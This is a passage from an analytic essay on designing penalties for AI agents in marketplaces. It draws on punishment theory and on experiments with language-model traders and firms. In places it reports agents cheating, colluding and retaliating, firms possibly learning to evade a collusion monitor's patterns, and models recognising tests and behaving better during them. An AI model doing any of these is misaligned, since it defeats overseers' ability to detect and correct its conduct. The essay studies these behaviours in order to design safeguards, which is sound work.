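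When a seller cheats on a computing job, penalising the seller also protects its other customers, so it seems unfair for the injured buyer alone to pay 10 for the investigation. If one job in fifty leads to an investigation, a charge of 0.20 on every job would cover the cost, and no agent would have to be willing to punish at a loss.

Retaliation can benefit an agent even when only two agents interact. In simulations by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, vengeful agents did better than agents that ended the relationship after a breach. But the vengeful agents retaliated by refusing to help their partner, which also spared them the loss that helping involves, so the result doesn't show that agents should accept a loss to punish.

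### When the punished agent hits back

A penalised agent may retaliate against whoever penalised it. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), people could contribute to a common fund, punish one another and then punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. Software agents can also retaliate. In the simulated town, offenders attacked agents that had reported them. Some language models, however, imposed almost no penalties, such as GPT-4o in the game with two groups.

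Retaliation can also hit the wrong people. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on similar games in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, participants punished high contributors as much as low contributors. Such punishment was sometimes severe enough to cancel the benefits of allowing punishment. Free riders may have been taking revenge on the people they suspected of punishing them.

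Credible threats are as useful to a bully as to a victim. *The Rational Bully*, by the economist David Friedman, discusses a killing in a bar brawl that the killer immediately regretted. Friedman argues that such violence can be rational and can be deterred. A reputation for extreme violence makes other people back down, and a killing happens when the threat fails. In a marketplace, a seller might similarly commit itself to attacking any buyer that reports it. If the buyer is equally committed to reporting, both lose.

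Communication may help. In an experiment with counter-punishment, Andrighetto and colleagues found that groups contributed and earned more whenever their members could communicate. They also compared their results with earlier experiments and found no sign that counter-punishment lowered cooperation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis are less optimistic about punishment between peers, citing evolutionary models in which it is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, when players can punish in many ways.

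A marketplace that imposes fixed penalties avoids much of this problem. A seller can't easily take revenge on a program that debits its bond, and the marketplace can hide the name of the buyer that complained. It can also require proof of a breach before penalising a seller, which protects sellers that have kept their agreements. Sellers may still guess who complained, especially if they have few customers.

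### Vengeful dispositions in powerful systems

Building an agent that retaliates may be much riskier than writing a list of fines. In 2023 Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving advanced AI, wrote about preventing AI systems from becoming spiteful. They define spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. An agent that wants those who wronged it to suffer fits this definition. If such an agent had a great deal of power, one mistaken accusation could cause irreparable damage.

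Friedman and Singh's game shows how such a desire could go wrong. They represent vengeance as satisfaction that grows with the harm done to a cheat, equal to v multiplied by the natural logarithm of the harm. Suppose v is 2 and each unit of harm reduces the vengeful player's own payoff by 0.1. After a breach, the player gives up 2 to inflict 20 units of harm. Its total satisfaction, after subtracting its losses, is about 3, compared with 1 if its partner had cooperated. An agent that really pursued this quantity would prefer its partners to cheat and might try to provoke them.

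One reply is that a retributive rule doesn't need to include a desire for harm. An agent could follow the instruction "after a proven breach, file a claim for 70" without gaining anything from the seller's loss. It would have no reason to provoke breaches, exceed the amount or look for someone else to blame. This reply works well for an ordinary program that follows the instruction exactly.

Retribution works less well as a design rule for language models, whose behaviour developers shape through training. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it acts elsewhere, so training it to retaliate might also make it more hostile in other situations. The marketplace can avoid that risk by penalising sellers through its own software, so that the trading agents need no disposition to punish.

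### A commitment made for forward-looking reasons

The philosopher John Rawls pointed out in 1955 that justifying a practice differs from justifying an action within it. A legislature may create punishments because they reduce crime, while a judge sentences someone because that person broke the law. In the same way, a marketplace's designers can choose fixed penalties for their future benefits, and its software can then apply them without checking whether each penalty will do any good.

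This provides most of the expected benefits of retribution. Sellers know that a breach will cost them 70, even in a last dealing and even if nobody will learn anything from the penalty. The designers can include a cap and publish the list in advance. They need some forecasts to write the list, but not a new one for every breach.

A forward-looking designer may be tempted to abandon the penalties when it is time to impose them. *Emotions as strategic signals* raises a related objection to Frank, arguing that his theory relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation and that critics have refuted it. Gauthier's idea is that rational people can stick to a commitment even when they would gain more by breaking it. If the critics are right, a rational person cannot simply decide to carry out a pointless threat.

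Suppose a marketplace will close on Friday and investigating a breach costs it 10. On Friday it has no future breaches to deter, so it saves the money and sellers cheat. Penalising a seller on Thursday would not prevent Friday's breaches, so the marketplace has no reason to investigate then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. The marketplace can avoid this by giving up control of the penalties in advance. If every seller's bond sits in a contract that nobody can alter, and the investigations are already paid for, the software will take 70 for a proven breach on Friday as on any other day. This arrangement does not require anyone to be irrational, vengeful or even willing to punish at the time.

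The commitment must still allow the marketplace to correct its mistakes. A seller that can show it delivered the job should get its money back, even if this makes penalties slightly less certain. The marketplace should also be able to change the penalties for future agreements. If it finds that a fine of 70 deters nobody, it can drop the fine and require escrow for new orders, while still collecting from sellers that cheated under the old terms. A strict retributivist would keep fining new cheats as well, because they deserve it. Since nobody in this marketplace can show that a program deserves to lose anything, desert seems a poor reason to keep a penalty that doesn't work.

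## Choosing among the justifications in systems of many agents

A marketplace that gives up desert as a justification for its penalties still has four others, but each works only on some agents. An agent with no money cannot compensate anyone, and a suspension has little effect on an agent that can return under a new name. The choice therefore depends on which agents use the marketplace and whether it can prevent breaches without penalties.

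### What each justification needs

| | Lasting identity | Foresight | Assets to lose | Identifiable victim | Dispositions someone can change | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Until the penalty is paid | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | No | Yes, or something else of value | No | No | Yes |
| Incapacitation | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rehabilitation | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
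| Restoration | No, if somebody else can pay | No | Yes, or an insurer's | Yes | No | No |

An owner can supply much of what its agent lacks, including money and foresight, but not moral responsibility. If the agent cannot deserve a penalty, the owner deserves one only for the owner's own conduct, such as telling the agent to cheat.

### Three sellers that cheat

Suppose three sellers each take 50 for a computing job and never do it. The first keeps no memory between jobs and belongs to a known firm. The second has traded for years and has a bond of 200. The third is anonymous, and its owner can copy it for almost nothing. The marketplace catches a quarter of such breaches, so a penalty has to exceed 120 to deter breaches.

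| | Memoryless agent of a known firm | Long-lived agent with a bond | Anonymous agent that is cheap to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Charge the firm more than 120 | Take more than 120 from the bond | Require a deposit before the first sale |
| Retribution | Penalise the firm only if it was at fault | Take 70, if the agent can deserve it | Take 70, if anyone can find a culprit |
| Incapacitation | Restrict the firm's account | Restrict the agent only if it is likely to cheat again | Restrict every new account |
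| Rehabilitation | Have the firm change the instructions or the model | Retrain the agent | Nobody to ask |
| Restoration | Have the firm pay the buyer 70 | Pay the buyer 70 from the bond | Pay the buyer from a deposit or an insurance pool |

With the known firm, deterrence conflicts with desert. If the firm told its agent to be honest and tested it properly, a retributivist would charge it nothing beyond compensation. But compensation of 70 costs the firm an average of only 17.50 per breach, and each breach saves it 30, so the firm would have no financial reason to fix the fault.

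Suppose the long-lived agent has broken one agreement in 500. Deterrence still requires a penalty above 120, because other sellers are watching. Incapacitation gives no reason to suspend the agent, since buyers gain from dealing with a seller this reliable. Retraining the agent might make it worse.

The bond creates a further conflict over who gets the money. If the agent breaks two agreements and the marketplace keeps a fine of 125 for one of them, 75 of the 200 bond remains for two buyers who have lost a total of 140. If the marketplace pays both buyers first, 60 remains for fines. The agent loses 200 either way, so both orders deter equally, but paying the buyers first is clearly better for restoration.

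The marketplace can do very little once the anonymous seller has the money, so it has to act before the sale, either by requiring a bond, as Alston proposes for such agents, or by paying only on delivery. A bond above 120 is large for an honest newcomer that will earn 20. Payment on delivery avoids the bond, but the newcomer must then find the 30 to run the job.

### Eight ways to run a marketplace

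*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several of these approaches in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, traded for 200 rounds. Each could make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two, so a one-for-one swap gave each side a profit of 2. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing back.

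Ng and Shen instructed the agents to maximise their own gains and told them they had no obligation to cooperate. The agents could always send messages, and they remembered how past partners had behaved. Ng and Shen added 4 "trolls" (programs that always cheated) after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150.

The table gives the average gain per honest agent in each of eight versions of the market.

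| Version | Rule | First 50 rounds | Last 50 rounds | All 200 rounds | Closest justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program makes the swap if both agents ask it to | 359 | 407 | 1,556 | None |
| Severed links | Agents can drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 | Incapacitation |
| Regulator | Automatic warnings, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, then suspension for three rounds | 318 | 319 | 1,288 | Deterrence, then incapacitation |
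| Talk only | No formal rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 | None |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays its victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 | Restoration and deterrence |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 | Deterrence |
| Complaints | A guilty agent pays 5, of which its victim receives 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 | Restoration and deterrence |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 | Deterrence, or retribution as a design rule |

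Only mediation, severed links and the regulator did better than talk alone. Mediation, which is not a punishment, did best, finishing 29% ahead of talk. When both agents handed a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat, and an agent that declined to use it lost nothing. The agents designed the mediator by proposing and voting on rules, and they used it for 58% of trades. Gains under mediation rose in every 50-round period, even as trolls grew to nearly half the population.

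For the computing job, the equivalent is an escrow service that exchanges the 50 for the finished job. But the simulation's mediator could always tell whether both sides had the goods they had promised, so a real escrow service might perform much worse.

Contracts failed mainly because agents avoided them. Agents made only 2,717 trades in the version with contracts, compared with 12,563 with talk alone. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that fell due. Ng and Shen suggest that agents saw the penalty as a risk, while honest agents gained little from enforcement because they would have kept their word anyway. The penalty of 6 was twice what a missing unit was worth to the victim, so only half of it was compensation.

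The poor results for complaints and costly sanctions are harder to explain. Ng and Shen say that agents left sanctioning to others and that fees deterred them from complaining. Filing a complaint cost 1, and a failed complaint cost another 2. A victim gained 2 if it won and lost 3 if it failed, so filing was worthwhile only if it was more than 60% sure of winning. However, if agents had ignored these options, they should have done about as well as with talk alone. They did much worse, even in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls had arrived.

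Honest agents may have penalised one another. Each unit an agent spent on a sanction took 3 from its target, so the two lost 4 in total. Or the threat of penalties may have made agents more reluctant to trade. Either effect would be a reason not to leave punishment to the traders.

The reputation system treated newcomers too generously. Every agent started with a perfect score of 1, and each trade moved the score a tenth of the way towards 1 for a success or 0 for cheating. A troll could cheat six times in a row and still have a score of 0.53. That generosity does not explain why reputation did worse than talk before the trolls arrived.

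The regulator produced the most equal gains. Two of its four triggers concerned agents that produced or traded too little, so it may have helped partly by making agents work rather than by deterring breaches.

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, with a single model, so the small gaps between talk, contracts and reputation could be due to chance. When they later used language-model saboteurs to attack the mediated market, honest agents' gains ranged from 13% below the original result to 14% above it. The gaps between mediation and the two worst versions are much larger than this variation.

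### Why contracts worked better elsewhere

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and contracts ranked first. A score of 0 is the result if everyone cheats, and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average score after a simulation in which better-performing models replaced worse ones.

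| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, also showing the records of its past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract here was a set of payments that depended on what the players did. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two cheats get 1 each, and an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves it with 0. Suppose the contract makes an agent that cheats a cooperator pay its victim 2. The cheat then gets 1, less than it would have earned by cooperating, and the victim gets the 2 it would have had if nobody had cheated. The payment exactly compensates the victim, and it also deters cheating because the cheat always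 has to pay.

The marketplace's contracts lacked these advantages. Its agents had to negotiate a new contract for each trade, whereas CoopEval's agents voted on one contract for the whole game. Honest agents in the marketplace were also already trading successfully, because they dealt repeatedly with the same partners. In CoopEval, the newer models almost always cheated without a mechanism, so contracts had far more room to improve outcomes.

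Tewolde and colleagues also proved that rational players could sustain full cooperation under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. But universal cheating remains stable under all four, so the theory could not predict which would work best in practice.

Reputation did badly partly because agents did little to reward a good record. They usually cheated partners that had cheated in the previous round, as deterrence requires, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Designers of a marketplace that shows agents each other's records cannot assume the agents will reward honesty. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones might use records better.

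### One principle for the aim, another for the limits

A designer who wants to deter cheating without being unfair can adopt a mixed theory. According to notes from Pomona College, Hart's version takes the general aim of punishment from the consequentialists and the rule about whom to punish from the retributivists.

Hart argued that the rule against punishing non-offenders holds even if desert is not the aim of punishment. Pomona College's *Hart's Combined Theory* quotes his observation that people value the rule even when the law is wicked. For example, Nazi Germany forbade people to help some persecuted groups, and punishing someone who had not broken that law would have added another injustice.

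Hart's rule is useful for software because a marketplace can follow it without deciding whether a program can be blamed. The rule requires that the party that pays has broken the agreement, but not that the breach was morally wrong. Even if a marketplace wrongly enforced a price-fixing agreement, fining a seller that had kept it would be a further wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that mixed theories still seem to use people as a means to the general good, even if only within limits. An owner that pays an extra 50 to discourage other sellers might well make this objection. The marketplace could answer that the owner accepted the rules before trading and benefits from them. That answer is weaker if the owner has nowhere else to trade.

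The legal scholar Norval Morris's theory of limiting retributivism applies the same idea to the size of a penalty. According to *Sentencing Principles in Theory and Practice* (Frase, 1997), desert sets an upper limit and occasionally a lower one, and other aims determine the penalty within those limits. One of these aims is parsimony, which *Punishment Purposes* defines as a preference for the least severe penalty that achieves its purposes.

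Suppose any penalty from 50 to 150 would be deserved for failing to do the computing job, and the marketplace sets the lowest of these that deters.

| Chance of detection | Deterrence requires more than | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 50 |
| 50% | 60 | Just over 60 |
| 25% | 120 | Just over 120 |
| 10% | 300 | 50 |

When the marketplace catches only one breach in ten, an agent that cheats loses an average of 15 per breach under the highest permitted penalty of 150, which is half of what it saves by cheating. Raising the penalty from 50 to 150 would therefore do no good, so under parsimony the penalty stays at 50.

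Frase (2003), in *Limiting Retributivism*, calls this the consensus model and finds some version of it in almost every American state. Robinson (2003), in *The A.L.I.’s Proposed Distributive Principle of ‘Limiting Retributivism’*, doubts that the model gives other aims as much influence as their supporters expect. Under the proposal he examines, judges may rely on deterrence and similar aims only to the extent that these work, which is often small. The marketplace in the table likewise uses the lower limit when deterrence fails.

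The order of the steps also matters. McLeod (2023) argues that judges should set the upper limit before they consider what good a penalty might do, because otherwise they are tempted to exaggerate what the offender deserves. A marketplace that has just calculated that it needs a penalty of 300 may be similarly tempted to judge 300 fair.

Limits on punishment are hard to base on desert when the offender is software. If a program deserves no punishment and its owner was careful, desert sets the upper limit at zero, which leaves only compensation. A marketplace that wants to charge more than compensation has to base its limits on something else, such as the harm to the buyer.

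### Starting small and escalating

A marketplace can also adjust a penalty to the offender's history. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that the long-lasting ones generally used graduated sanctions, with small penalties for first or minor breaches and larger ones for repeated or serious breaches. A small penalty reminds someone who made a mistake or faced an emergency that others are watching, without driving them away.

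John Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres proposed a similar scheme for regulators in 1992, which they drew as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines towards the loss of a licence. In Braithwaite's later version, restorative justice is at the base, for offenders willing to put things right. Deterrence is in the middle, for those that weigh what they stand to gain and lose, and incapacitation is at the top, for those that respond to neither. The regulator does not have to know in advance which kind of offender it faces, which is a considerable advantage with software because designers often cannot tell how an agent will respond.

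A pyramid for the seller of the computing job might look like this:

1. After a first breach, it pays the buyer 70 and receives a warning.
2. After another, it also pays a fine of 60.
3. If it cheats again, buyers pay it only on delivery.
4. If it still fails to deliver, the marketplace closes its account.

Compensation has to start with the first breach. If that breach led only to a warning, an anonymous seller could cheat once under each new name and never reach the fine. The steps in punishment should also depend on the share of agreements a seller breaks, not just the number. A seller that breaks 10 agreements out of 10,000 is far more reliable than one that breaks 3 out of 5, but a system that only counted breaches would exclude it first.

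*Institutional AI* tested graduated sanctions on firms run by language models. Two firms repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make, and without rules they often divided the market so that each dominated one product. In one version, a written rule forbade this. In another, a program checked for signs of market division and moved offenders from a warning to fines and then suspension. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Firms could return to good standing by behaving well. *Institutional AI* calls the published set of these states and the permitted moves between them a governance graph. Its rules are written in a format based on one that Ostrom helped devise.

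| | No rule | Written rule only | Graduated sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Each column covers 90 runs with six combinations of models, and sanctions reduced average collusion in all six. But the experiment did not include a flat fine, so it cannot show that starting with mild sanctions helped. Firms received 303 warnings and 427 fines, which suggests that warnings alone often failed. The program suspended firms only 12 times and rejected 244 other requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough.

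The program also looked for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms might have learned to avoid those patterns while coordinating in some other way. The paper acknowledges this risk. It also calls the routes back to good standing "restorative", but they restored only the offender's position, and nobody compensated the customers.

### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

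Authorities that fight cartels have long experience with penalties. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how these authorities' methods might apply to AI agents. It suggests lowering an agent's score or reward, removing abilities such as access to tools or shared memory, and excluding the agent from dealings with others. Exclusion could begin with a restricted market for agents on probation and end with a permanent ban.

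Leniency can supplement the penalties in the pyramid. Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A marketplace could use leniency when several agents cheat together. Suppose three agents check a seller's work, and the seller bribes two of them with 10 each to approve a worthless file. Either would do better to report the scheme for a reward of 20, so a seller that expects this might not offer the bribe. But agents could invent schemes and take turns reporting them to collect the rewards.

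Idowu and colleagues identify two obstacles that are worse for software than for firms. Results are hard to trace to a particular agent or part of its training, especially when agents coordinate without an explicit agreement. Developers can also reset an agent's identity more easily, by changing a penalised model by 1% and releasing it as a new one.

Some measures suggested for disrupting cartels would make broken agreements more common. These include hiding agents' identities, changing their names over time and regularly replacing participants. Such measures make it hard for agents to build the trust they need to collude, but agents also need trust to trade honestly. For example, a buyer cannot avoid a known cheat whose name changes every week. As a compromise, the marketplace could know who every agent is while the agents see only temporary names. The marketplace could then still collect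 penalties, but buyers would depend on it to warn them about bad sellers.

### Deterrence, repair or prevention first

Supporters of deterrence can argue that it requires no theory of what software is. An agent need not understand a rule, feel guilt or deserve punishment, as long as it or its owner responds to penalties. *Institutional AI* found that a written prohibition had little effect on collusion, but enforced penalties had a large one. Deterrence can also allow the seller to break an agreement to prevent a failure at a hospital. In Ng and Shen's marketplace, sanctions failed when traders had to pay to impose them, but automatic penalties did better than talk, so supporters can reasonably blame the failure on charging traders for enforcement.

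One reason to put repair first is that paying the buyer 70 makes up its loss whatever the agent is like, while nobody can be sure that a fine will change what an agent does. When the marketplace collects from more than 43% of cheats, the same payment also deters them. If the payment does not deter them, the marketplace can add a fine and still put repair first. But compensation also rewards false claims. A dishonest buyer could gain 70 by denying that it received its job, whereas it would gain nothing from a fine that went to the marketplace.

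Prevention has the strongest experimental support. Mediation did best in Ng and Shen's marketplace, and blocking offences worked better than penalties in the simulated town. Escrow does not require the marketplace to find the cheat, judge it or collect from it, so it works even on anonymous agents. It also cannot fine an honest seller by mistake, although it can wrongly withhold payment. But prevention covers only what software can check, and it gives whoever runs the mediator a great deal of power. A dishonest operator could approve its own agents' worthless files.

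A marketplace can combine these positions by using escrow for the payment, compensation for any remaining loss and fines for the breaches it rarely catches. They differ on where to spend additional money. If checking finished jobs is cheap, spending on prevention is likely to do the most good. If nobody can judge the quality of a job until weeks later, escrow would delay every honest seller's payment, so a bond that pays compensation looks better.

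### Building agents that obey the law

Penalties would matter less if agents were unwilling to break the rules. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that in high-stakes uses the law should require AI agents to refuse to act illegally, even when their owners order it. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their owners. If a marketplace catches one breach in four and charges 70 for each one caught, the average penalty per breach is 17.5, and a henchman will cheat whenever its owner would gain more than that. An agent built to keep its agreements would still do the job, so the proposal is most valuable where detection is poor.

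*Law-Following AI* gives several reasons not to rely on penalties after the fact. Illegal acts by capable agents may be hard to detect, it may be difficult to prove that an agent caused the harm, and a company may be unable to pay. Legal immunities often protect governments and their officials. Human officials have reason to fear prison or a lawsuit themselves, while an agent acting as a henchman takes into account only what happens to its owner.

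The law already shapes other artificial actors, such as companies, in advance. States grant charters only to companies with lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve those that repeatedly break the law. The proposal would give AI agents legal duties but no rights, which avoids the question of whether they are persons. If a knife could recognise a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even though people now blame only the stabber.

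The proposal would not prevent every broken agreement, because its priorities are constitutional law, criminal law and basic rules against harming others. An agent could follow all of these and still break a contract, then pay the damages. Designers would have to add a commitment to keeping agreements and decide when an emergency justifies breaking one.

It is also hard to know whether an agent has the right disposition. *Law-Following AI* suggests testing agents before they take on sensitive work, and having government agents refuse to deal with uncertified agents. But some recent models identify situations as possible tests, and they may behave better as a result. The paper accepts that current training methods give no strong guarantee of obedience.

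Owners may not want law-following agents either. The paper describes each legal constraint on an agent as "a tax on the principal's goals", and predicts substantial demand for henchmen, agents that would break the law for their owners, unless the law discourages it. It therefore presents its proposal as a complement to liability for owners and developers.
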